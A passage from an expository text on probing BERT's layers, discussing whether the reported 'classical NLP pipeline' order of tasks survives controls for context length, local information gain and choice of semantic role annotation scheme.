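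Kunz and Kuhlmann chose pairs of tasks that differ in difficulty but in little else. For the first pair, they used a single probe to predict parts of speech and measured its accuracy separately on usual and unusual tags. Separate scores are useful because a combined score mostly reflects words that need no context.

The second pair concerns the dependency tree. The probe takes the vector of one word and predicts how many positions away that word's syntactic parent or grandparent is. In "The cat chased a small mouse", the parent of "small" is "mouse", one position to the right, and its grandparent is "chased", two positions to the left. Kunz and Kuhlmann left out distances above 15.

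They expected unusual tags to emerge in deeper layers than usual ones. They also expected grandparents to emerge in deeper layers than parents, as earlier work on recurrent networks had found. They trained the probes on data from 1,000 random sentences in a treebank, a collection of sentences that linguists have parsed by hand. The probes had one hidden layer of 64 units, and every score is an average over 10 random seeds. The table shows the results for English BERT-base.

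| Label | Most available, layer alone | Most available, with layer 0 | Largest gain (local baselined) | Largest gain (local conditional) | Share from layer 1 | Share from layers 1–2 | Share from layers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual tag | 4 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 31% | 60% | 83% |
| Unusual tag | 7 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 46% | 63% | 75% |
| Parent | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 37% | 55% | 79% |
| Grandparent | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 37% | 53% | 57% |

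When each layer is examined alone, both pairs are in the expected order, and all four labels are most available between layers 4 and 7. But by the local conditional measure, every label gains most at layer 1, the first layer where any context is available. (By the local baselined measure, usual tags gain most at layer 2.) The first three layers supply between 57% and 83% of the gains, compared with the 25% they would supply if the gains were spread evenly.

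Kunz (2024), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, concludes that the first layers contribute most of the new information and that the model then preserves it. The middle layers score highest because small later additions have accumulated on top of this early information. On this account, a best score at layer 7 is no evidence that anything in particular happens there.

In English BERT, the largest gain for grandparents comes at the same layer as the largest gain for tags. This is hard to reconcile with a strict pipeline, where the parser adds nothing until the tagger has finished. The two tasks still differ in how much information is gained at later layers.

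As expected, BERT gains information about parents in earlier layers than information about grandparents. The two are almost level after layers 1 and 2, but layer 3 adds 24% of the total gain for parents and only 4% for grandparents. More than two fifths of the gain for grandparents comes above layer 3.

Whether usual or unusual tags come first depends on the layer at which they are compared. After layer 1, unusual tags have made 46% of their total gain and usual tags 31%, but after layer 3 the usual tags are ahead, 83% to 75%. Unusual tags gain more from the first layer of context, and they also have more left to gain afterwards. Some are easy to recognise, such as "record" as a verb after "to", while others presumably need more of the sentence.

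The shares for usual tags are also fractions of a smaller total gain, because accuracy on these tags is already much higher at layer 0. If a probe gains only five points in all, half a point of noise is a tenth of the gain. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) suggests pairing a baseline like that of Hewitt and colleagues with a ceiling, the best prediction that the full input would support, so that readers can see how much a probe could have gained.

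The pattern varied considerably across the seven BERTs that Kunz and Kuhlmann tested, each for a different language. On average, the gain came earlier for unusual tags than for usual ones, the reverse of what they had expected. The largest local conditional gain came at layer 1.3 for unusual tags and layer 2.1 for usual ones, and layer 1 supplied 35% of the gain for unusual tags and 24% for usual ones. By layer 3, the average cumulative shares were practically equal, at 77% and 76%.

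All four labels belong to the lower half of the pipeline order, so the study can't show whether semantic roles or coreference also gain most at layer 1. The compression scores for BERT-base provide partial evidence. Their gains over layer 0 rise later for coreference than for dependencies and semantic roles, which suggests that information about coreference is gained late as well as being most available in late layers.

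### Skipped layers and uncounted losses

Local measures work best if information builds up one layer at a time. BERT's skip connections make this uncertain, because they let information pass through a layer unchanged. A layer might also add material that makes a label harder to read, and the next layer might cancel it. If accuracy went from 80% to 76% and back to 80%, the local baselined measure would show a gain of 4 points at the last step, although the label was just as readable two layers earlier.

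Kunz and Kuhlmann concede that strong oscillations of this kind would weaken all the local measures. The English results for tags show little sign of them, as the gains are largest at the start and then shrink. The cumulative probes of 2019 have an advantage here because they keep access to earlier layers, and so don't lose information that they could later regain.

The shares don't include losses. This matters when comparing tags, because unusual tags often show both steeper gains in the first layers and heavier losses in the last ones. A share of 46% at layer 1 shows how the gains were distributed, but not how much of them survived. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest running the local measures from the top layer down to capture losses. This would need no new probes. In the invented example, the loss at layer 4 is A(3, 4) − A(4) = 87 − 83 = 4 points. Kunz and Kuhlmann also report that the baselined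 and conditional versions produce very similar patterns. The difference between the two versions is exactly the loss, so the loss at any one step is probably small, but small losses can still add up over eight or nine layers.

The conditional version has its own weakness because it compares a probe on two layers with a probe on one, and a longer input can raise accuracy even when it adds no information. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) doubled the length of ELMo's context-free vectors by attaching a copy of each vector to itself. With all the training data, accuracy hardly changed, going from 72.7% to 72.9%, but with little data the longer vectors did clearly better. An advantage of a few tenths of a point doesn't matter at layer 1, where unusual tags gain around ten points, but it could account for a good part of the measured gain in the upper layers, where gains are close to zero.

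### Early gains and neighbouring words

Layer 1 dominates, and Kunz and Kuhlmann suspect that the features that help the probes most there are surprisingly shallow. Their 2020 experiments support this. They gave a probe the vector of a single word from English BERT-base and trained it to identify a nearby word from a vocabulary of 8,282. At layer 0 it was right at most 12% of the time. It identified the next word 62.3% of the time at layer 3, and the previous word 51.2% of the time at layer 2. For words two positions away, its best accuracy was 24.2%, at layer 6, and for words three positions away it was 14.7%, around layer 5.

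A vector in the low layers also records the word's immediate neighbours fairly well. A probe could use them to learn that a word after "the" is probably a noun, even if BERT didn't represent nouns at all. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis and argue that none of the usual controls in probing studies can rule it out. A layer-0 baseline can't, because layer 0 has no information about the neighbours, and neither can random tags, which test only whether the probe can memorise.

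They then use the hypothesis to reinterpret the pipeline order. Part-of-speech tagging depends mostly on the word and its direct neighbours, which are easiest to recover in the low layers. Parsing and semantic tasks need words further away, which are easiest to recover in the middle layers. The tasks would therefore line up in roughly the order reported in 2019 even if BERT only collected context from an increasingly wide area.

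The results for parents and grandparents fit this reading. A word's grandparent is usually further away than its parent. In English BERT, parents are most available at layer 5 and grandparents at layer 6, about where words two and three positions away are also easiest to recover. But this match doesn't prove that the probes rely on neighbouring words, since a probe may not use all the information available to it. Shallow cues are also a weaker objection for tagging than for parsing. Traditional taggers worked largely from a word and its neighbours, so a layer that makes this combination easy to read provides much of the information that tagging needs.

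## How context length in the test data changes the order

If BERT's lower layers mostly collect context from nearby words and its higher layers from more distant ones, a task's place in the layers depends partly on how far apart the relevant words are in the test sentences. The same tasks could then appear in a different order on short, simple sentences than on long ones. Slobodkin and colleagues found that seven tasks can appear in 196 different orders in BERT-base, depending on the mix of context lengths in the data.

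### What counts as context length

Context length is the minimum length of text that a model has to process to make a given prediction. Slobodkin and colleagues calculated it from the spans that edge probing supplies. If a task has one span, the context length is the length of that span, and if it has two, it is the length from the start of the earlier span to the end of the later one.

In the sentence "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", labelling "Disney" as an organization has a context length of one word. Labelling "is a global brand" as a verb phrase has a context length of four, as does linking "Disney" to "it". The dependency between "it" and "brand" has a context length of five. The semantic role of "The important thing about Disney" has a context length of six, because the verb "is" also counts.

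The study used all eight tasks from 2019 except part-of-speech tagging. A part-of-speech tag belongs to a single word, so its context length would always be one.

Context length is a rough measure of how much context is needed to label a span, and it can be too low or too high. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the entity "toronto" has a context length of one, but a reader needs the word "smoked" to tell that it is a team. For constituents, the measure can be too high, because a verb phrase may be twenty words long and still be recognisable from its first word. Tenney and colleagues found that a probe on ELMo's context-free vectors matched the full ELMo model on constituents once it could also see two words on either side of each word.

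The measure also makes one-span and two-span tasks look more alike than they are. A probe labeling "is a global brand" receives the vectors of all four words, but a probe linking "Disney" and "it" receives only the vectors of those two words. Anything it needs from the words between them must have reached those two vectors through BERT's attention.

### How the mix of lengths moves an average

Suppose BERT resolves short-context examples at low layers and long-context examples at high layers, whatever the task. A task whose dataset has many long-context examples will then have a high average layer, even if it is otherwise no different from other tasks. The figures below are invented.

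| Task | Layer for short examples | Layer for long examples | Share of short examples | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 | 80% | 4.0 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 30% | 6.5 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 80% | 5.0 |

BERT treats tasks A and B identically at each context length, but their average layers are 2.5 apart. Anyone who saw only the averages would conclude that BERT handles task A first.

Averaging across lengths even reverses the order of tasks B and C. At each length, BERT resolves task B one layer earlier than task C. But task B has mostly long examples and task C mostly short ones, so task B's average is 1.5 layers later. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled.

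The table weights every example equally, but the expected layer weights layers by the points a probe gains there, so a group of examples counts in proportion to its size multiplied by its average gain. Short examples that a probe already gets right at layer 0 bring no gain and hardly count. The expected layer therefore depends on the mix of lengths among examples that need context, which can be quite different from the mix in the corpus.

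### The 196 orders

Slobodkin and colleagues grouped each task's examples by context length, with three lengths per bin, and worked out where in BERT-base the examples in each bin are resolved. A task's average layer can fall anywhere in the range these bins span, depending on how many examples each bin contains. If the ranges of two tasks overlap, the choice of test data can put either task first.

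Mixing the context lengths differently can produce 196 orders of the seven tasks, far too many to treat the 2019 sequence as a fixed property of BERT. But seven tasks can be ordered in 5,040 ways, and over 96% of those orders never occur however the lengths are mixed, so the tasks are not interchangeable.

For 196 orders to be possible, at least eight pairs of tasks must be reversible. Seven tasks form 21 pairs, and knowing which task comes first in each pair determines the full order. If only seven pairs could go either way, there would be at most 2⁷, or 128, orders. Any pair that is not reversible also keeps its order at every fixed length, since a dataset whose examples all have the same length is an extreme mix of lengths.

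Two of the reversals the paper reports are between named entities and dependencies, and between semantic roles and constituents. The second is more damaging to the 2019 claim, which puts constituents two places before semantic roles and treats that gap as part of the step from syntax to meaning. However, both reversals compare a one-span task with a two-span task, and context lengths are least comparable between such tasks. A ten-word constituent and a semantic role that stretches over ten words don't make the same demands on BERT, so the reversal may be partly due to how the study measures length.

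Someone could produce the 196 orders by deliberately choosing the test data. Ordinary corpora don't differ as extremely, so realistic datasets would presumably produce far fewer orders.

### Separating the task from the length

To compare two tasks without this problem, Slobodkin and colleagues borrowed mediation analysis from research on cause and effect. A mediator is something through which a cause has its effect. Here the choice of task affects the context lengths, and the context lengths affect the layer. The whole difference between the averages of tasks B and C is the total effect:

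total effect = average layer of B − average layer of C

The direct effect is the difference that would remain if both tasks had the same lengths, for example those of task C:

direct effect = the sum, over all lengths, of (share of C's examples with that length) × (layer of B at that length − layer of C at that length)

In the invented example, the total effect is 6.5 − 5.0 = 1.5 layers. The direct effect is 0.8 × (3 − 4) + 0.2 × (8 − 9) = −1 layer. The remaining 2.5 layers come from the difference in context lengths. The overall averages therefore give the wrong sign for the difference between the tasks themselves.

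The direct effect can depend on which task's mix of lengths is used to calculate it. Suppose task B's long examples were resolved at layer 10 instead of layer 8, so that task B came one layer before task C on short examples and one layer after it on long ones. With task C's lengths, the direct effect would be −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6. With task B's lengths, it would be −0.3 + 0.7 = +0.4. Which task comes first would then depend on the length of the examples, so a researcher should report the results for each length.

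The paper recommends that researchers comparing tasks look for such mediators and control for them before drawing conclusions from the order of the averages. It tested context length, but other dataset properties could have the same effect.

### Whether longer examples really need higher layers

The argument depends on a link between context length and layer depth. The clearest evidence comes from comparisons within a single task, because the labels and the probe's format stay the same. In Jawahar and colleagues' test of subject-verb agreement, the average distance between subject and verb rises from 1.5 to 13.3 as the number of misleading nouns between them rises from zero to four.

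Their scores can be used to calculate the layer at which 90% of the improvement from layer 1 to the best layer is complete, though the paper doesn't do this. It is layer 6 with no misleading noun, layer 7 with one, layer 8 with two or three, and layer 9 with four. A shift of three layers within one task is large for a 12-layer model. Applying the same kind of rule to Fayyaz and colleagues' compression scores also puts semantic roles and coreference three layers apart. However, the shift mainly concerns the last part of the improvement. Half of the improvement is complete by layer 4 with no misleading noun and by layer 5 with one to four.

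These sentences become longer and more confusing at the same time, so we can't tell from them which change matters. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects. They tested three models, including BERT-large, with structural probes, which estimate a sentence's parse tree from the distances between word vectors. To lengthen a sentence without adding a misleading noun, they put adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves." A distance of three words lowered the probes' accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

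Diego-Simón and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping the subject and verb adjacent but nesting them deeper in the sentence, like "fox" and "protects" in "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", and accuracy fell again. Length is therefore only one kind of difficulty, and two tasks matched for length may still differ in how deeply their examples are nested. Because the study probed a single layer of each model, it shows that distance makes syntax harder for a probe to recover, but not that BERT resolves distant links at higher layers.

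Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, trained structural probes throughout BERT-base and scored each type of dependency separately. At the point in the model where the probe works best, accuracy averaged over the types drops steeply over the first few words of distance and then levels off. This again shows that distant links are harder to read, but it doesn't show that BERT resolves them at higher layers. The scores of Jawahar and colleagues remain the more direct evidence that length and depth are related within one task, even though length and confusion rise together in their sentences.

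The effect of distance also differs between types of dependency. Accuracy falls almost perfectly with the logarithm of the distance for negations and auxiliary verbs, but not for conjunctions or clauses that serve as the object of a verb. The variety of words at the head of the dependency also matters. Vigneaux and colleagues found that distance and this variety together predict most of the differences between types. An analysis of the pipeline tasks that controls only for length would not account for this variety.

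Uncontrolled length may also affect newer evidence for an order in BERT. *Derivational Probing* reports that both sizes of BERT build a parse from the bottom up, with lower expected layers for small units such as the subject phrase than for the links between the main verb and its direct dependents. The study used only single-clause sentences, but it describes no control for distance. The main verb's links are often longer, so BERT might simply be connecting near words before far ones. In the study's example "The concert caused a major stir", "stir" is three positions from "caused" but only one from "major".

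The same paper contains some evidence against the idea that longer links always take more layers in a transformer. In GPT-2, unlike in BERT, the small units and the main verb's links had nearly the same expected layers. The comparison is imperfect, though, because GPT-2 reads only from left to right.

Results from other models are mixed. *Decoding Probing* (2024) compared 41 grammatical tasks in GPT-2 XL and found that the model needs more layers to capture a feature when the sentences are more complex. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) tested more recent models on mathematical problems, where later steps build on earlier ones, and found no evidence that harder problems led to deeper computation. This is a weak objection to the findings on BERT, because solving a problem is very different from labelling a span, but it suggests that harder examples do not always require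 higher layers.

### Other differences between the 2019 datasets

The eight tasks differ in more than context length. Tenney and colleagues list the dataset sizes. The words per example and the share reached at layer 0 are calculated from their numbers. A training target is one span or pair of spans to label. The last column compares BERT-large's score at layer 0 with its score from all layers.

| Task | Source | Words per example | Labels | Training targets | Share of full score at layer 0 |
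|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | OntoNotes | 19 | 48 | 2,100,000 | 91% |
| Constituent | OntoNotes | 19 | 30 | 1,900,000 | 79% |
| Dependency | English Web Treebank | 16 | 49 | 204,000 | 84% |
| Named entity | OntoNotes | 19 | 18 | 128,000 | 95% |
| Semantic role | OntoNotes | 26 | 66 | 599,000 | 83% |
| Coreference | OntoNotes | 19 | 2 | 248,000 | 83% |
| Semantic proto-role | Penn Treebank | 21 | 18 | 7,600 | 93% |
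| Relation | Web text (SemEval) | 17 | 19 | 6,900 | 68% |

Even tasks from the same corpus use different mixes of sentences. The semantic role task averages 26 words per example because its dataset counts a sentence once for every predicate, and long sentences have more predicates. The dependency task has the shortest sentences of all the tasks.

The source corpus is the easiest of these differences to rule out. Five of the tasks come from OntoNotes, and their centres of gravity in BERT-large follow the order given in the abstract of *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. Dependency labelling is the only task in that order that comes from another corpus, and it is also the only one out of place. A difference between corpora therefore can't have produced the order and may even have made it less clear, although the middle three OntoNotes tasks are less than 0.6 of a layer apart.

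The amount of training data tends to shrink along the pipeline order. Parts of speech and constituents have more than three times as many targets as any other task, and proto-roles and relations have the fewest by far. But this probably didn't create the order. When Whitney and colleagues ranked ELMo's layers with very little data, the lowest layer did best, so scarce data should shift a task toward lower layers rather than higher ones. Scarce data may be one reason why proto-roles and relations have such low centres of gravity for semantic tasks.

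The number of labels shows no clear trend along the order, but coreference, the task with the highest centre, has only two. Research on speech models suggests that this could matter. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) varied the number of classes in a word-recognition task by changing how many examples a class needed to be included. With many classes, the information that a probe could extract rose and fell across the layers. As the number of classes shrank, the curve changed until it no longer rose at all. The model was the same throughout, so the shape of the curve depended on the design of the task. If the same thing happened in BERT, having only two labels would make coreference peak at a lower layer, so again this would not explain its high position.

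Examples that need no context affect the two 2019 measures differently. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, 89% of part-of-speech tags are already correct at layer 0. The expected layer leaves these out, so its low value for parts of speech is not just a result of easy words. But the probe learns the mixing weights from all the tags, most of which it could predict from the word alone, and this may lower the centre of gravity for parts of speech.

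Researchers have controlled some of these differences, but never all of them together. Slobodkin and colleagues controlled context length. Kunz and Kuhlmann compared pairs of tasks on the same sentences, but covered only the lower half of the pipeline. Other studies kept the text fixed and compared annotation schemes for semantic roles. Nobody seems to have remeasured the order of all the pipeline tasks in BERT with equal amounts of training data and equal numbers of labels.

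### Length as part of the task

A defender of the pipeline order could reply that coreference naturally involves long contexts. Pronouns often refer to something many words back, while determiners nearly always stand close to their nouns. If needing a wider context is part of what makes coreference a high-level task, then controlling for length removes some of what the researchers wanted to measure.

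Tenney and colleagues found evidence that the tasks differ in this way. They gave a probe ELMo's context-free vectors for each word and the two words on either side. The probe captured 80 to 90% of ELMo's performance on parts of speech, dependencies and the core semantic roles, such as who did something and to whom. It fell further short of the full model on coreference, proto-roles and the other semantic roles, such as purpose and cause.

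Matching for length also makes the examples less typical. Pairs of mentions three words apart are an unusual sample of coreference, with many cases like "Mary hurt herself". Constituents of twenty words are mostly clauses and long verb phrases. The result may be correct for those examples but weak evidence about either task as a whole.

The reply is a good objection to treating the direct effect as the only true difference, because a mediator such as context length can be one of the ways in which a task has its effect. The total effect is the right measure of how deep in BERT a task's examples are usually resolved in ordinary text.

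But the context lengths in a dataset depend on researchers' choices as well as on the task. In the coreference data, Tenney and colleagues created the negative examples by pairing all mentions that the annotators had not marked as referring to the same thing. Most of these pairs don't involve difficult pronouns, and their distances depend on where the mentions are in the sentence. The probe receives the whole argument for semantic roles but only its main word for proto-roles. In the Disney sentence, that choice alone changes the context length from six words to four.

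Accepting the reply also means giving up part of the original claim. If the order of the tasks came entirely from length, with coreference late only because it often involves distant words, the order would still be a real regularity. But it would not require separate steps for syntax and meaning, and no task would depend on the one before it. A long syntactic dependency would be resolved later than a short coreference link, whereas a traditional pipeline handles syntax before coreference.

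## How the annotation scheme moves semantic roles

Even when context length is controlled, two tasks in the pipeline order still differ in their source texts, training data and labels. Semantic roles allow a cleaner comparison because linguists have annotated the same sentences under several competing schemes, also called formalisms. In *A Matter of Framing*, Ilia Kuznetsov and Iryna Gurevych kept the text fixed and found that changing only the scheme changed which layers of BERT a probe drew on.

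### One sentence in four schemes

In "John gave Mary a book", the verb "gave" is the predicate, the word that names the event, and "John", "Mary" and "a book" are its arguments. "Mary was given a book by John" has a different subject, but John still gives and Mary still receives. Role schemes therefore give each participant the same label in both sentences, but the labels differ between schemes.

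| Scheme | "John" | "Mary" | "a book" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | Arg0 | Arg2 | Arg1 |
| VerbNet | Agent | Recipient | Theme |
| FrameNet | Donor | Recipient | Theme |
| Semantic proto-roles | high ratings for volition and awareness | high ratings for awareness and sentience | high rating for change of possession |

(The proto-role entries are the properties that a reader would probably rate highly.)

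PropBank numbers its semantic roles. Arg0 is the participant most like a typical agent and Arg1 the one most like a typical undergoer, while the meaning of the higher numbers depends on the verb. In an active sentence, Arg0 is usually the subject and Arg1 the object, so a probe that detects grammatical structure can nearly always predict the label. One exception is "The window broke", where the window is the subject but still Arg1 because it is the thing that breaks.

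VerbNet has about 30 roles, such as Agent and Instrument, each defined the same way for all verbs. It groups verbs by the constructions they allow, which puts "earn", "fetch" and "gain" in one class. FrameNet groups predicates by the kind of situation, or frame, they describe, and gives each frame its own roles. "John sold Mary a book" and "John gave Mary a book" have the same grammar, and in both John is Arg0 in PropBank and Agent in VerbNet. FrameNet labels him Seller in the first sentence and Donor in the second, a distinction that can be made only from the verb.

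Semantic proto-role annotation follows the linguist David Dowty, who in 1991 replaced the list of roles with two clusters of properties, Proto-Agent and Proto-Patient. Annotators rate each argument on every property, such as how likely it is that the participant acted on purpose.

The "semantic roles" in the 2019 order were PropBank roles. Proto-roles were a separate task, and their mixing weights were nearly even across the layers. Kuznetsov and Gurevych point out that PropBank is the scheme most closely tied to syntax, so its position near syntax in BERT might reflect the choice of PropBank as much as the nature of semantic roles.

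### Separate weights for the predicate and the argument

Kuznetsov and Gurevych tested this with multilingual BERT, a 12-layer model with the same design as BERT-base, trained on Wikipedia text in about a hundred languages. Their English text has 11,300 sentences with 23,900 arguments. Its original labels come from PropBank, and a resource called SemLink supplies the matching VerbNet and FrameNet labels. The German text has 2,800 sentences with 5,500 arguments, also labeled in all three schemes. Because every scheme labels the same pairs of words, context length can't explain any difference between the schemes.

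They kept the edge-probing format but made the probe simpler. It receives one vector for the predicate and one for the main word of the argument, and it has no hidden layer. It also learns two sets of mixing weights where the 2019 probes had learned one, so the predicate and the argument can draw on different layers. The probe then computes

score of a label = u · p + v · a

Here p is the weighted mixture of the predicate's vectors, a is the weighted mixture of the argument's vectors, and each label has its own learned vectors u and v.

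As the formula shows, a linear probe adds the predicate's contribution to the argument's. For FrameNet, the verb "gave" can rule out Seller, Buyer and every other role outside the Giving frame, whatever the argument is. The argument's vector then has to show that John is the giver and not the thing given. These two kinds of information need not be in the same layers, so it helps to use separate weights for the predicate and the argument.

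Kuznetsov and Gurevych also trained the same probe on simpler tasks, which they call anchor tasks, to find out what kind of information each word supplies. These tasks were to predict a word's position in the sentence, its identity (word type), its dictionary form with a coarse part of speech (lexical unit), its exact part of speech, and its dependency label. If the predicate's weights for a role scheme resemble the weights for word type, the probe may be using the predicate mainly to learn which word it is.

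They measured the resemblance between a task's weights and an anchor task's weights with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets are identical. Tenney, Das and Pavlick had used it to compare a task's weights with equal weights. Centres of gravity can't measure this resemblance, because different sets of weights can have the same centre. In a model with layers 0, 1 and 2, the weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 have the same centre as the weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, but the divergence between them is 1.2 bits.

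### What moved and what stayed

The probes did well in English, with 96% accuracy for PropBank, 94% for VerbNet and 92% for FrameNet. In German the figures were 71%, 73% and 59%, which Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute to the lack of training data. The table shows the centres of gravity, which would be 6 if every layer had equal weight.

| Task | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the sentence | 3.13 | 4.61 |
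| Word type | 4.80 | 5.20 |
| Lexical unit | 4.99 | 5.09 |
| Part of speech | 5.29 | 5.75 |
| Dependency, head word | 5.36 | 6.01 |
| Dependency, dependent word | 5.57 | 5.99 |
| PropBank, predicate | 5.47 | 5.18 |
| VerbNet, predicate | 4.28 | 5.24 |
| FrameNet, predicate | 4.36 | 5.13 |
| PropBank, argument | 6.11 | 6.12 |
| VerbNet, argument | 6.05 | 6.06 |
| FrameNet, argument | 6.16 | 5.75 |
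| Inference between sentences | 6.28 | 6.15 |

For arguments in English, the annotation scheme makes almost no difference to which layers the probe uses. All three centres lie within 0.11 of each other, and the layer weights resemble those for two grammatical anchor tasks, dependencies and parts of speech, whether the label is Arg0 or Donor.

The predicate's position in the layers does depend on the scheme. The English PropBank predicate falls between the positions of the two words of a dependency. The VerbNet and FrameNet predicates are more than a layer lower, and their weights resemble those for word type and lexical unit. One would expect this because the possible FrameNet roles depend on the verb's frame, while PropBank reuses the same few role numbers for every verb.

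Kuznetsov and Gurevych add that VerbNet uses deeper, more syntactic layers than this word-level picture suggests, which fits its grouping of verbs by construction. The centres of gravity give little support for this, since the VerbNet predicate lies 0.08 of a layer below the FrameNet one in English and 0.11 above it in German.

German PropBank has the same numbered labels as the English version, but for its predicates the probe uses layers well below those for dependencies, as it does with VerbNet and FrameNet. This is likely because the German data began as a FrameNet-style corpus called SALSA, which researchers converted semi-automatically to PropBank-style numbers for a shared task in 2009. English PropBank assigns its numbers without reference to frames, but the German numbers are consistent within a frame, so information about which group a verb belongs to helps a probe predict them.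 The name of a scheme isn't enough to predict which layers a probe will use, and Kuznetsov and Gurevych recommend that probing studies always state both the scheme and its version.

### The order of roles and syntax

"Semantic roles after syntax" was therefore a finding about English PropBank. A rough calculation, which the paper doesn't make, shows how much depends on this choice. If we average the two centres for each task, English dependencies come to 5.47. PropBank roles come to 5.79, so they follow syntax, as in 2019. FrameNet roles come to 5.26 and VerbNet roles to 5.17, so they precede it. In German, dependencies come to 6.00 and all three role schemes lie between 5.44 and 5.65, again before syntax. (A probe with a single set of weights would not necessarily learn the average of the two sets, so these figures only suggest what the 2019 method would have found.)

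Kuznetsov and Gurevych conclude that their main results mirror the 2019 sequence. Tasks about single words use lower layers, while inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, uses the highest. However, the English centres rise by only 1.5 layers from word type to inference. The inference probe also had just 2,500 examples, and its centre was close to 6, the value that equal weights on all layers would give.

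They also see a pipeline inside the role task. Traditional systems first determined the verb's sense, using features of the word itself, and then found and labelled the arguments, using features of the parse. The probe's weights show a similar division between a lower, word-like predicate and a higher, syntax-like argument. The predicate part of the task therefore falls at the level of words, while the argument part stays slightly above dependencies in English. On this account, it makes little sense to look for a single layer at which BERT handles semantic roles, because the layer differs between the two words that the probe receives.

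### Fewer labels or less meaning

The schemes differ in their number of labels as well as their closeness to syntax. In English, the probe chooses among 5 labels for PropBank, 23 for VerbNet and 189 for FrameNet. With an untrained model, the PropBank probe is still right 67% of the time, compared with 47% for VerbNet and 18% for FrameNet. The PropBank probe may have little use for the verb's identity simply because it has so few labels to choose from.

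The data are evidence against a steady effect of this kind. FrameNet has eight times as many English labels as VerbNet, but the centres for their predicates are almost the same. In German, the number of labels ranges from 10 for PropBank to 300 for FrameNet, but the predicates' centres differ by at most 0.11. Having only five labels could still make a difference, even if having ten doesn't. Merging VerbNet's 23 labels into five and retraining the probe would test this, but Kuznetsov and Gurevych didn't try it.

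The German PropBank result would be the best evidence that the content of the labels matters if the German corpus were larger. It has less than a quarter as many arguments as the English one. Whitney and colleagues found with part-of-speech tags in ELMo that small training sets can favour low layers. The German PropBank predicate might therefore appear in low layers because the probe had too few examples to learn from the higher ones. Training an English probe on 5,500 arguments would show whether the PropBank predicate moves to lower layers in English too.

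All these positions come from mixing weights, not from the scores of single layers. The objection that the weights compensate for short vectors is weaker here than usual, because the three schemes annotate the same text and so use the same vectors. But Kuznetsov and Gurevych don't report how much the centres vary between training runs, and nobody seems to have scored VerbNet or FrameNet roles one layer at a time. Description-length scores do exist for PropBank roles, and they peak one layer below those for dependencies.

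### Knowing the verb and knowing its sense

Kuznetsov and Gurevych infer from the low position of the VerbNet and FrameNet predicates that BERT's lower layers encode the sense of a verb. A simpler explanation would be that the probe relies on the verb's identity, which is fully available at layer 0. "Gave" nearly always belongs to the Giving frame, so knowing the verb is enough to rule out most of FrameNet's roles. The probe would need to distinguish senses only for verbs like "run", which means different things in "run a marathon" and "run a company".

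Conia and Navigli (2022), in *Probing for Predicate Argument Structures in Pretrained Language Models*, tested sense directly by training a probe to predict a verb's PropBank sense from its vector in English BERT-base. A linear probe was right 84.7% of the time from layer 0 and 84.8% from a model with random weights, mostly because verbs tend to occur in their first listed sense. With a weighted average of all layers, it reached 94.4%. The layer weights were almost even, with a slight preference for the top layers. The probe therefore used the lower layers of BERT-base, but sense is not clearly concentrated there.

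In a second task, the probe had to predict which roles occur with the verb in a given sentence, such as Arg0 and Arg1 with "loved" in "He loved everything about her". The weights fell mostly on layers 6 to 10, with almost none on the top and bottom layers. In a traditional system, the verb's sense is identified first and determines which roles are possible. The weights for the two tasks don't follow that order. If anything, the sense probe relied more on the topmost layers than the role probe did.

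Conia and Navigli also tested multilingual BERT. In both English and Chinese, the probe for sets of roles gave almost no weight to the first five layers, which makes it less likely that the model's many languages explain the results on the three schemes. The predicate's weights also sat higher here than in Kuznetsov and Gurevych's PropBank task, where their centre was 5.47. Both tasks use PropBank labels and the predicate's own vector, so the difference must come from what the probe has to predict. Knowing which verb it is can help the probe label a given argument, but to predict which roles are present, it needs a verb vector that has gathered information about the rest of the sentence, such as whether a sentence about a window breaking names who broke it.

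The word class of the predicate matters too. Nouns can also be predicates, and some, such as "writer", name their own agent. For nouns, the weights for senses and for sets of roles followed the same trend across the layers, but for verbs they did not. A probe for sets of roles trained on verbs scored 63.3 F1 on nouns, below the 68.5 of a probe trained on nouns using a model with random weights. The term "semantic roles" therefore covers several kinds of information in BERT, even within one annotation scheme.

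### Proto-roles and the subject of the sentence

Proto-roles allow a finer test of whether closeness to syntax determines which layers a task relies on, because each property is a separate task with its own weights. Kuznetsov and Gurevych trained a probe for each of eleven properties on 9,700 examples. The table gives R², which is 1 if the probe predicts the ratings perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting their average.

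| Property of the argument | Group | R² | R², untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is sentient | Proto-Agent | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Is aware | Proto-Agent | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Acts on purpose | Proto-Agent | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Causes the event | Proto-Agent | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Exists physically | Proto-Agent | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Changes location | Proto-Agent | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Is stationary | Proto-Patient | 0.39 | 0.05 |
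| Changes state | Proto-Patient | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Changes possession | Proto-Patient | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| Comes into existence | Proto-Patient | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Is destroyed | Proto-Patient | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Every Proto-Agent property scores higher than every Proto-Patient one. An early draft used the average squared error in the ratings, which hid this pattern. By that measure, the probe for destruction (0.61) looked better than the one for acting on purpose (0.87). Presumably few participants are destroyed, so a probe can keep its error small by always giving a low rating.

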